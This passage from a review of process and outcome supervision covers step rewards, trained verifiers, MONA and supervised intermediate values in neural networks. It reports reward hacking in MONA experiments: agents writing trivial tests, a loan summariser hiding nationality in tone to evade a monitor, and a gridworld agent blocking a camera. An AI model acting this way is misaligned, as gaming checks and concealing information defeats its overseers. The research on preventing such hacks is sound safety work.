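For a proof that deserves 0.5, an honest and well-argued assessment brings the total to 0.62. If the model instead claims the proof is perfect, the score it gives itself is off by 0.5, and the total is at most 0.50. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the best strategy is to find and repair the flaws before finishing.

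The resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results took a great deal of computation at test time. The model started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then went through up to 16 rounds of revision. Experts judged the final proofs, so the scores measure whether the written arguments are valid, which the AIME figures do not. But the study compared the model with other developers' systems, not with a copy trained on final answers using the same data and computation, so it does not isolate the effect of grading for rigour.

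Proof grading also blurs the distinction between process and outcome supervision. The score depends on whether every step is justified, as in process supervision, but it is a single score for the model's final output, as in outcome supervision. The verifier reads the problem and the proof, so any earlier reasoning by the model affects the score only through the proof. Because people want the proof itself, judging its steps is a more thorough way to judge the outcome.

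The team needed expert labels mainly at the start. To label new proofs, they ran the verifier many times on each one and used further checks to confirm or reject the flaws it reported. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

### Step and outcome rewards under equal settings

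In July 2026, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) published a more direct comparison, *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K under several rewards. Every run used the same base model, problems and number of training steps, with five attempts per problem. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The process reward was the share of the model's solution steps that matched a calculation in the dataset's solution, with a penalty for solutions that were much too long. Other runs mixed the two rewards.

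| Share of the reward based on steps | Correct final answers, 1,319 problems (%) | Logically valid solutions, 45 problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.75 | 40 |
| 10% | 49.30 | not reported |
| 50% | 57.40 | not reported |
| 90% | 61.10 | 60 |
| 100% (process only) | 63.73 | 22 |

Rewarding steps alone produced the most correct answers but the fewest valid solutions. The paper's abstract says this model produced more valid steps than the outcome-only model, but the detailed results show the opposite. Its solutions were long and repetitive, and sometimes contradicted themselves. The reward gave credit for each matching calculation but did not check whether the calculations formed a coherent argument. The process-only model produced 10 valid solutions and the outcome-only model 18, a difference that could be due to chance with only 45 problems. The model with 90 per cent of its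 reward based on steps produced 27, which is harder to attribute to chance and suggests that even a small reward for the answer helped keep the reasoning coherent.

Partial credit probably explains some of the gain in accuracy. If a model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, all five attempts fail in 59 per cent of cases. Every attempt then gets the same outcome reward, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Under the process reward, an attempt that finds the 6 masks a day but gets the total wrong still scores higher than one that gets both wrong. A larger model that succeeds more often would benefit less from partial credit.

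Despite equal settings, the process reward used more information than the outcome reward, because it drew on the complete human solutions rather than one number from each. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution also usually gives the final answer, so the process-only reward still included some outcome feedback. The experiment shows that a small model can benefit from rewards based on worked solutions that already exist, but not that step labels are worth buying. Palandye and colleagues also reported a single accuracy for each mixture, so it is hard to tell whether the dip at 10 per cent is a real effect, as they suggest, or variation between runs.

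*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied the same balance on logical reasoning tasks. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the model did worse after reinforcement learning than before it on abductive tasks, which ask for the best explanation of some observations. This happened with both training mixtures tested. Performance recovered when 20 per cent of the reward came from matching a reference line of reasoning and 80 per cent from the final answer.

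Both studies took their step rewards from reference solutions. Such rewards cannot be gamed in the way a learned judge's can, but reference solutions exist only for some tasks, and the rewards may penalise a valid alternative route. Learned judges are more flexible but less reliable. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the main difficulty as adding their feedback to GRPO without losing the reliability of a checked answer.

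### Learning to check steps from outcome labels

Labelling costs would matter much less if outcome labels could train a model to judge steps well. The outcome reward model in the GSM8K study had already learned to do this to some extent. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026) showed that the effect can be much stronger when the judge model writes out its reasoning before deciding.

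The TIPS method trains a verifier that reads a problem and a finished solution, writes out its reasoning, marks each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final answer is correct. The reward is 1 if this prediction is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the verifier marked the steps. But GRPO applies the same advantage to every token, so if careful checking leads to better predictions, training reinforces the checking too.

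Fan and colleagues support this idea with an inequality. Let Z be the verifier's written reasoning, Y the true validity of the steps, D the true correctness of the answer, and R what the network represents before it starts to write. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(error rate) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the number of bits of information about the steps that the written reasoning adds to R. H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the answer before the verifier writes anything, H_b is the uncertainty that corresponds to the verifier's error rate, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if we knew whether each step was valid. If the answer is initially as uncertain as a coin toss, the verifier errs 10 per cent of the time, and the steps fully determine the answer, the bound is 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits.

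The inequality does not guarantee that the verifier can locate a mistake. If the steps determine the answer, knowing that the answer is wrong already provides information about the steps, because at least one must be invalid. A verifier could satisfy the bound without identifying which one, so the case for TIPS depends on the experiments.

The main test was ProcessBench, in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. Training used 3,200 solutions with outcome labels and no step labels.

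| Verifier, based on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model | Labels used in training | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct version, before training | none | 63.8 |
| Instruct version, TIPS | 3,200 outcome labels | 77.7 |
| Instruct version, best earlier outcome-only method | 197,000 outcome labels | 45.3 |
| Instruct version, SCAN | step labels from sampled continuations | 61.7 |
| Thinking version, before training | none | 60.3 |
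| Thinking version, TIPS | 3,200 outcome labels | 85.2 |

With the same 3,200 solutions, the two earlier outcome-only methods scored less than 29. These comparisons use the same base model, and the one with 3,200 solutions also uses the same number of labelled solutions, but the amount of computation differs. The Instruct version trained with TIPS wrote about 1,800 tokens per solution, while the earlier methods score steps without writing any reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the human labels that OpenAI had collected scored 56.5, but its base model was different and older, so its lower score is weak evidence about the value of human labels.

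In one control, the verifier output its labels without reasoning first, and training raised its F1 by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with written reasoning. In another, the researchers trained the same model to solve problems, rewarding correct final answers, to see whether better mathematics alone would explain the improvement. Its ProcessBench score fell slightly, from 63.8 to 62.8, so learning to solve problems did not improve error detection as learning to judge solutions had.

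The effect depends on how closely the steps and the outcome are linked. On tasks for AI agents, the thinking version's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7 to 49.1 per cent. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action or stopped looking for evidence too soon, and then no single step is clearly wrong. The effect also depends on the base model. With an older 7-billion-parameter model, outcome predictions improved quickly, but the ProcessBench score peaked early and then declined. The model had apparently learned to predict whether a solution was wrong without locating the error. All the successful base models could already reason at length, so TIPS may be strengthening an existing ability to check steps more than creating one.

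Better error detection had little effect on final accuracy. Fan and colleagues used their verifiers to choose among eight solutions written by another model, much as Lightman and colleagues had done with reward models. Training raised the thinking version's ProcessBench score by almost 25 points, but the rate at which it selected a correct answer, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, rose only from 72.8 to 73.3 per cent. A perfect selector would have reached 78.1 per cent.

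Two annotators with doctoral-level training also read the Instruct version's feedback on 60 ProcessBench solutions. The feedback correctly located the first error in 47 of them, but accurately explained it in only 38 of those 47. DeepSeek's team had added the second check on its proof verifier to prevent the same kind of fault, a correct verdict with an unsound justification. The TIPS verifier learned to find wrong steps from outcome labels, but those labels did not directly reward accurate explanations, just as answer feedback does not directly reward correct steps in a solution.

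## Experiments that reward actions by foresight and not by their results

The TIPS verifier scores individual steps, but it learned to do so from final answers. Under one definition, process supervision means judging a step by whether it is sound in advance, never by how well it worked. This definition depends more on the source of the judgement than on the number of steps judged, so the verifier's scores count as a form of outcome feedback.

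### Judging a step before anyone knows the result

Ought's 2022 post explains the idea with the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had seen the results of many similar missions.

The post also describes three versions of an AI business adviser. In the outcome-based version, a developer trains a network on business returns, which favours decisions that look good in hindsight. In the process-based version, the network imitates decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor, who has AI tools for examining them thoroughly. An intermediate version imitates human decisions but uses a black-box predictor of long-term results to choose among those that look equally good in advance.

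Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two main reasons for rewarding foresight over results. For tasks such as setting policy or forecasting decades ahead, results arrive too late to train on. And for a capable system optimised for measured results, corrupting the measurement may eventually be easier than doing the task.

As they remarked, neural networks are always partly outcome-based, which limits how far this approach can go. Their example was MuZero, a game-playing program that includes a network for predicting how a move changes the position. Although this network looks like a separate model of the game, it need not represent the game in any way a person would recognise, because training adjusts it together with the program's other networks to get high rewards. So even if a developer scores a network's proposals by foresight, training still fits the network's internal layers to those scores.

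Stuhlmüller and Byun also expected constant pressure to supervise outcomes. A team that tracks an overall metric can almost always improve it by training all the components together, but the components then lose their clear, separate roles.

### What the proposal needs in order to work

In 2023, Byrnes started from a similar doubt. If an AI thinks unobserved and then prints a step, that step is itself the outcome of a hidden process. Karnofsky's version of process supervision allows this, as long as the AI cannot act on the world while it thinks and an auditor rates some of its proposals before anyone carries them out. According to Byrnes, this version also requires that each rating applies only to what the AI did since its previous action, and that training treats everything earlier as fixed.

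Suppose an agent gains a little improper influence over someone without anyone noticing, and that influence helps it finish its task. Outcome feedback would reinforce the behaviour, and the agent might go further next time. If training instead rewards actions by foresight, the training signal doesn't depend on what actually happens, so the success doesn't reinforce the behaviour. Byrnes agreed that this solves the problem of accidentally rewarding such behaviour.

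The AI still learns from the ratings to make its proposals look better than they are, although Byrnes considered this much less dangerous than learning to seize power. The AI may also learn to plan ahead during its thinking time and acquire its own goals about the future. Because the ratings depend partly on what an auditor expects to happen, these goals could help the AI score well in training but later lead it to do something harmful.

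Byrnes's stronger objection was that this approach would make the AI less capable. Suppose an AI designing an aircraft proposes emailing a bolt supplier to ask what temperature was used to temper its steel. Since training rewards proposals only by the auditor's rating, the auditor would have to recognise this email as the useful one among perhaps a million similar proposals, which could require redoing much of the project. In another example, the AI asks to buy a laser safety standard for $225 to settle a doubt. The auditor cannot tell whether the AI has that doubt, so training favours purchases that look informative to the auditor over those that would actually inform the AI.

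Byrnes thought that rewarding actions by foresight might eventually limit an AI so much that it could do nothing significant, but that it might not limit the systems of the time at all and might even improve them. He assumed that advanced AI would learn mainly through reinforcement and planning, and warned that his forecast might not apply to language models.

### How MONA cuts off credit from later results

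Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned the same idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high return through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps.

In state sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …],

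where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and E is the average over what may happen next. MONA favours the action that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The optimisation is myopic because it ignores all later rewards. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer thinks ahead, but must not look at the action's actual results.

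A simplified version of one of their environments shows the effect. An agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program. A grader scores the tests for correctness, and this score counts for a tenth as much as the share of tests the program passes. Suppose the grader gives thorough tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, and the program passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests but all the trivial ones.

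| Tests written | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit to the tests, ordinary RL (γ = 1) | Credit to the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

If the agent starts by writing each kind of test half the time, trivial tests have an advantage of +0.195 under ordinary reinforcement learning and −0.005 under MONA. Both methods give the same two rewards, but MONA uses the reward for the program only to train the writing of the program. For language models, the researchers implemented this by splitting each recorded attempt into one-step episodes before the usual update.

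The MONA paper also proves a theorem about incentives using a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which quantities affect which others. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts for the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward. Under MONA, they stop at the current step, which includes the overseer's approval, so the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer.

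The theorem does not rule out hacks. An agent could take the first step of a hack because the overseer happens to approve of it, then learn to exploit the result.

### Writing tests that are easy to pass

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. In each environment, they gave both kinds of agent the same feedback, so the ordinary agents received step rewards too.

In the full version of the test-writing task, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024. The researchers told it to program badly so that training had something to improve. The agent had to write ten tests for each of 649 training problems, and another copy of the model graded whether each test was valid and correct. The grader's instructions did not mention how much of the problem the tests covered.

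After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was exploiting the setup. For a sorting problem, it wrote a program that returned the list unchanged and repeated the same test ten times with a list that was already sorted. Later it settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function for the sorting problem. Over ten runs per method, ordinary reinforcement learning earned more training reward, but MONA's programs did better on held-out tests.

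In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of the method's developers, why this worked. If the grader scored only correctness, trivial tests would score as well as thorough ones, and MONA would give the agent no reason to avoid them. Lindner replied that the grader probably also favored more comprehensive tests, as a person would, but that the team had not tried a grader that judged correctness alone. In the table above, MONA likewise favors thorough tests only because of the difference between 0.9 and 0.8. The ordinary agent hacked with the same grader, so cutting off the later reward did matter. But whether the MONA agent learned something useful depended on which tests the grader favored and on what the model tended to write at the start.

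MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. For example, some programs listed every test input with its expected output instead of solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty on long programs.

### Hiding nationality in the tone of a summary

In the second environment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers made up the data so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, but it matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

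The ordinary agent scored above this limit, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. Its summary for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 included praise for a "very low debt-to-income ratio". Its summary for an English teacher with the same figures included a warning that very little disposable income was left.

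The MONA agent scored close to 0.4. To check what caused the difference, the researchers changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the decision that counted as correct. This greatly reduced the ordinary agent's reward but hardly affected the MONA agent's. This is stronger evidence than the scores alone because it shows directly that the ordinary agent's decisions depended on nationality.

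The monitor's penalty did not cause the agent to conceal nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still used tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The researchers also tested how much the hack relied on cooperation between the two steps by giving the agent's summaries to a frozen copy of the original model and letting that copy decide. Early in training, the ordinary agent's summaries worked almost as well with the frozen copy as with the agent itself, so the agent was mostly exploiting how the original model reacted to tone. Later, the agent found a better code that it had also learned to read, and the frozen copy did worse.

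Filan also suggested that a summary may contain accidental traces of nationality, and that MONA still rewards the second step for detecting them. Lindner thought that stronger training might pick up such traces, although several bits of hidden information would be less likely to get through by accident than the single bit needed here.

### Blocking a camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box pushed in and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. This hack takes several steps, and the grid is small enough for exact calculation, so the researchers could vary how many steps of future reward the training counted.

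With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did not hack, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. When blocking the camera required more boxes, longer horizons were safe.

They also trained neural networks on this task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the released data. The ordinary agents hacked in 91.5 per cent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent, while the MONA agents hacked in none and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. Heath did not repeat the full training runs, so the paper confirms the published figures but is not an independent replication.

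In another experiment, the researchers started MONA training from a policy that always hacked. The policy unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. MONA can therefore remove a hack that an agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

However, the approval in this environment came from a policy, computed in advance by the researchers, that pushes in only one box. The experiment therefore shows what MONA can do with a good overseer but doesn't show how to obtain one. Another experiment, in which two agents bid in auctions, was inconclusive because the agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning never settled on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

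Lindner told Filan that the team had wanted more realistic demonstrations but had struggled at the time to train language models over many turns. Their test-writing setup, for example, was unrealistic because nobody trying to build a good coding agent would use it.

### How capable a MONA agent could become

Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA can improve on imitation. If rᴬ is the average future reward that an expert would collect after the action, MONA's ideal policy earns at least as much as the expert from every state, because it picks the best next action on the assumption that the expert will take over afterwards. Lindner gave the example of research, where a supervisor can often recognise a good proposal without being able to come up with it.

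This partly answers Byrnes's objection, because judging a step can be easier than finding it. But the theorem assumes the approval is accurate, and Byrnes's auditor had trouble knowing which email would help.

The researchers expected MONA to miss some excellent strategies that people do not understand. Their example was move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts and turned out to be brilliant. Filan doubted the example because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and suggested that some of AI's opening moves would be better examples. To measure how much performance is lost by missing such strategies, Filan proposed training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur and seeing how far it could surpass that amateur.

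In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, but to monitor them and correct the rewards when they noticed a hack. They intended MONA for future systems whose hacks people could not detect.

### Where the difference in kind lies

Setting γ to 0 and adding rᴬ to the reward turns the first formula into the second, so MONA is ordinary reinforcement learning on one-step episodes. Similarly, a loss on an intermediate quantity is ordinary supervision with a longer output. The horizon can also be set anywhere between one step and the whole task, so MONA and standard reinforcement learning differ in horizon only by degree.

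Both methods had the same rewards at the same steps, so extra targets do not explain the difference. Training on the sum of those rewards produced hacks in all three environments, even though many people would call it process supervision. Lindner noted that the term now usually means rewarding individual steps while still optimising the sum of the rewards. The earlier sense required that later results not affect how earlier actions were trained.

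That requirement also applies to the approval, but the formula doesn't show whether the approval meets it. An approval of 0.9 produces the same update whether it comes from an expert's judgement or from watching how the action turned out. Checking that consequences have been kept out requires knowing how the overseer arrived at the number. Two training runs with identical code can therefore differ in what information their feedback contains.

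### When the approver learns from results

Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that depends on an action's consequences. In the loan task, they had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, this time to the frozen model. Limiting the horizon to one step did not prevent this. Step rewards calculated from sampled continuations, such as the advantages described earlier, therefore fail MONA's requirement even though they apply to single steps.

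The researchers ranked ways of forming the approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

- The overseer predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task.
- The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. The main experiments were meant to represent this case.
- The overseer relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market.
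- The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the resulting reward.
- The agent itself finishes the task in a simulator.
- The agent finishes the task in the real environment, which makes MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

A hack can return through a prediction market even if no one observes the real result. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary, expect a high reward and bid the price up. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it was valuable.

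More accurate approval is not always safer. Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem states that if the approval term rᴬ correctly gives the future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the environment's reward. In Camera Dropbox, pushing in two boxes earns more than pushing in one, so such approval would teach the agent to block the camera.

Filan said the danger arises when an overseer can foresee a high reward but not the bad way it will come about. For example, an AI might propose setting up a company that will predictably make money, but by means the overseer cannot predict. The overseer would have no reason to approve the plan if they could not foresee the profit, and would object if they could also foresee the means. Lindner agreed, but thought this situation was unlikely with human judgement and more plausible with a prediction market.

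Filan raised a related argument from a 2020 post by Richard Ngo about an AI that writes a book. A reader who approves the first paragraph may be imagining a book that sells well, without realising that it will be propaganda. Lindner accepted that a policy could earn high approval this way, but thought training was unlikely to find such a policy, because MONA never rewards the first paragraph for making later manipulation possible.

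Heath replaced the ideal overseer in Camera Dropbox with one that learned from recorded attempts. One classifier predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted whether it would lead to a hack, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath acknowledged that the agent may have learned too little to be able to hack.

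Heath's second classifier also needed examples labelled as hacks, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise hacks. If the records counted undetected hacks as successes, an approver trained on them would learn to favour the first steps of those hacks. MONA would then reinforce those steps one at a time, even though no later reward reached them directly.

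## Experiments that train hidden layers toward chosen intermediate values

Some experiments train hidden layers to hold particular values while the network also learns its main task. Approving an agent's actions, by contrast, sets no target for the activations that produced them. The targets in these experiments are usually fixed and the readings differentiable, so by the algebraic proof this is ordinary supervision. The proof doesn't show whether the trained network represents the intended value, whether its answer depends on that value, or whether accuracy rises or falls. The results vary with how freely the design lets the network reach its answer some other way.

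### Extra classifiers and borrowed activations

Early deep networks were hard to train because the error signal had to travel back from the output through many layers. Deeply supervised nets, introduced in 2014, gave the hidden layers their own error signal through the extra classifiers described earlier. According to *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015), every hidden layer had such a classifier. The hidden layers are trained toward the same target as the final output, so if a photograph shows a dog, every layer has to support the prediction "dog".

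Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, took their targets from a second network instead. A trained "teacher" processes an image, and a thinner, deeper "student" learns to predict the activations of the teacher's middle layer from those of its own. The loss is

½ ‖u − r(v)‖²,

where u stands for the teacher's activations, v for the student's, and r for an extra layer that converts v to the size of u. This loss trains only the lower part of the student. In a second stage, the whole student learns from the correct labels and the teacher's output probabilities, and the loss on the middle layer is gone.

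On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a 19-layer student with about 2.5 million weights classified 91.61 per cent of test images correctly, while its teacher, with 9 million weights, reached 90.18 per cent. When Romero and colleagues trained the same 19-layer network with a classifier on each layer, it reached only 88.2 per cent. They suggested that training early layers to predict the final class is too aggressive. But the student also learned from the teacher's outputs, so its lead over the network with a classifier on each layer does not measure the effect of the hints alone. The two effects were tested separately on handwritten digits, where one network made 1.9 per cent errors when trained on labels and 0.65 per cent with the teacher's outputs added. Adding hints as well reduced the error rate to 0.51 per cent, or 14 fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images.

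The student's answer depends on its middle layer, since everything passes through it. But after the first stage of training, nothing keeps that layer close to the teacher's values. Romero and colleagues described the hints as a way to find a better starting point for the weights.

Batch normalisation and residual connections, both introduced in 2015, soon made it possible to train networks of more than a hundred layers from the output loss alone. Deep supervision then became optional, and *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) warns that simple classifiers on hidden layers can lower the accuracy of very deep networks. *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* (2018) gave layers at different depths different targets, drawn from a hierarchy of concepts that leads up to the main task. Because these targets have their own meaning, researchers can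 check whether the network learned them.

### Imitating the steps of an algorithm

A known algorithm supplies correct intermediate values at no labelling cost. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022) uses this to train networks on 30 textbook algorithms, including sorting and finding shortest paths. The network treats each item as a node in a graph, and the nodes exchange messages and update their hidden states, with the same weights at every step. The loss is

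output loss + hint loss at step 1 + hint loss at step 2 + …,

where a "hint" is the state of the algorithm at that step, such as the current order of a half-sorted list. In the usual test, networks train on problems with at most 16 items and then face problems with 64. A network that had learned the algorithm's rule would cope with both. The first networks averaged between 38 and 52 per cent over the 30 algorithms.

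Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, asked whether the hints helped. Their version without hints beat the standard hint-trained network on 14 of 18 tasks. They had also improved its design, but in their results even the ordinary network without hints beat the hint-trained one on 12 tasks.

How a method uses hints also matters. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (2023), Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues observed that an algorithm often takes the same next step on different inputs. Bubble sort, for example, compares two neighbouring items regardless of the rest of the list. They therefore trained the network to predict the same next step for all such inputs. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova adapted the idea to training without hints by training the network to produce similar hidden states for lists whose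 items have the same relative order.

| Training method | Insertion sort, 64 items (%) | Floyd–Warshall shortest paths, 64 nodes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hints as extra loss terms | 75.3 | 46.5 |
| Hints, with matching predictions on equivalent inputs | 92.7 | 72.2 |
| No hints, ordinary network | 77.3 | 40.8 |
| No hints, improved network | 90.7 | 42.2 |
| No hints, with similar states for equivalent lists | 98.7 | not tested |

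Later results also favour training without hints. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reports an average score of 96.64 per cent over the 30 algorithms with a network that keeps a hidden state for every pair of nodes. Removing the hints improved the network's scores on most tasks, and the version without hints generally did better on problems with up to 256 nodes.

These results do not contradict the proofs about parity. Answers alone give gradient descent almost no signal on parity, but they evidently give a usable one on sorting. Training on the steps of a textbook sorting algorithm may even hinder the network, because it can process all the items in parallel while insertion sort handles them one at a time. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found that their network without hints settled nearly all of its output in the first few steps.

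### Steps learned beside the answer

A network trained on hints has one decoder that turns its hidden states into hints and another that turns them into the answer. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova compared the two decoders on insertion sort. The hint decoder's predictions moved gradually toward the final order, much as the algorithm does, but the output decoder's predictions did not follow them. They suggested that the network may treat the hints as a separate task, which would be a learned version of the bypass in the three-bit example.

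Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, examined the benchmark's standard network. During training, the output loss fell quickly while the hint loss barely moved, and the accuracy of the hint they tracked stayed low. They then applied the output decoder to the hidden states after each step, using 64 lists of 16 numbers. The decoded output was fully sorted for 32 lists after four steps and for 52 after ten. Insertion sort itself finished none of the lists before step 14.

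Here the network hardly learned the intended values and did not need them for its answer. Two details weaken this evidence somewhat. The loss curves cover 1,000 updates, whereas Rodionov and Prokhorenkova allowed up to 10,000, and more training might have improved the hints. The output decoder also normally runs only at the end. Its early success shows that the sorted order was available in the hidden states, but not how the network found it.

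### Removing the alternative route

One remedy is to let the network carry only the supervised values from step to step. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) forces every node into one of a few predefined states after each step. The network handles numbers such as distances separately and can only compare, move or add them.

Trained with hints as targets for its states, this design scored 100 per cent on six graph tasks, on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes, after training on graphs of at most 16 nodes. One task was breadth-first search, which visits a starting node's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. On the 1,600-node version of this task, a standard network got 98.5 per cent of nodes right but never got every node in a graph right. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed the restriction to fixed states, their network did no better than the standard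 ones. Because the number of states is finite, they could also check every possible transition by hand and guarantee that the trained network follows the algorithm on a graph of any size.

The restriction makes the network more dependent on its targets. Without hints, the discrete version never reached a perfect validation score on breadth-first search, the only task they tried. Mylonas and Spyropoulos found a more extreme case with a discrete network for insertion sort. It receives the result of each comparison between neighbours as an input, and has targets for the role of every node and the position of every number. One extra node gathers information from the whole list, which the network needs to determine when the current number has reached its place. When that step had a target too, the network sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers after training only on lists of 16. Without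 that target, it sorted none, even at length 16, although the information was available to it. An unrestricted network can often find its own way to the answer, but this one could only use the prescribed steps, so it failed when a single target was missing.

### Correct hints and a failure on larger graphs

A network can fit every hint and still stop following the algorithm if its hidden state can hold other information. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, trained networks on breadth-first search, using the set of nodes reached so far as the hint. They calculated each node's answer from the step at which the network first marked it as reached, so the answer necessarily depended on the supervised value. Of the 23 copies they trained from different random starting points, six failed on graphs that were both deep and densely connected.

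All six networks reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs. On a graph of 1,024 nodes, one network matched the search exactly until step 16, then began marking nodes as reached before the search had reached them. By step 17 it had marked every node as reached. Training did not penalise this error, because 99 per cent of the training graphs were at most five links deep.

The researchers traced the failure by intervening on the trained networks. Each node's hidden state received the number of links at that node, which breadth-first search does not need. Holding this input at a typical value repaired all six networks. Resetting the hidden states every four steps, while keeping the record of reached nodes, repaired five. The hidden states had therefore been carrying something besides the hint, and this extra content had no visible effect on small graphs. Adding 200 dense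 graphs to the training set also prevented the failure in this design. But some of the benchmark's own networks, which do not receive the number of links, failed in a similar way from a fixed step onward, so removing that input does not prevent all such failures.

### Answers computed from supervised concepts

Algorithms come with exact intermediate states, but most tasks do not. For these, Koh and colleagues proposed the concept bottleneck, in which one part of the network, g, predicts concepts that people have labelled, and a second part, f, computes the answer from those predictions alone. For an input x with concepts c and answer y, they compared three ways of training the two parts:

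- **Independent.** g minimises the concept loss L_C(g(x), c). Separately, f minimises the answer loss L_Y(f(c), y), using the true concepts as its input.
- **Sequential.** g trains in the same way first. Then f minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y), using the predicted concepts.
- **Joint.** Both parts minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) together.

The gradient from the answer reaches the part of the network that predicts the concepts only in joint training. The table gives the errors on the knee X-ray and bird photograph datasets described earlier. The severity of arthritis is a grade from 0 to 3.

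| Training | Error in arthritis grade (root mean square) | Wrong bird species (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| No concept targets | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| Concepts as extra outputs, no bottleneck | 0.425 | 16.2 |

On the X-rays, computing the answer from concepts did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential version needed about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. On the birds, every bottleneck raised the error. All three versions predicted the concepts accurately, getting 3.1 to 3.4 per cent of the bird attributes wrong. A linear probe on the standard network got 9.3 per cent wrong, so the concept targets changed what the network represented.

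The bottleneck helped more when the backgrounds changed between training and testing. The researchers pasted each bird species onto one type of background for training, such as a forest path, and then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misidentified 62.7 per cent of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2 per cent. Different species share attributes such as wing colour, so an attribute appeared against many backgrounds during training and the network was less likely to associate it with any one of them.

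### Correcting a concept by hand

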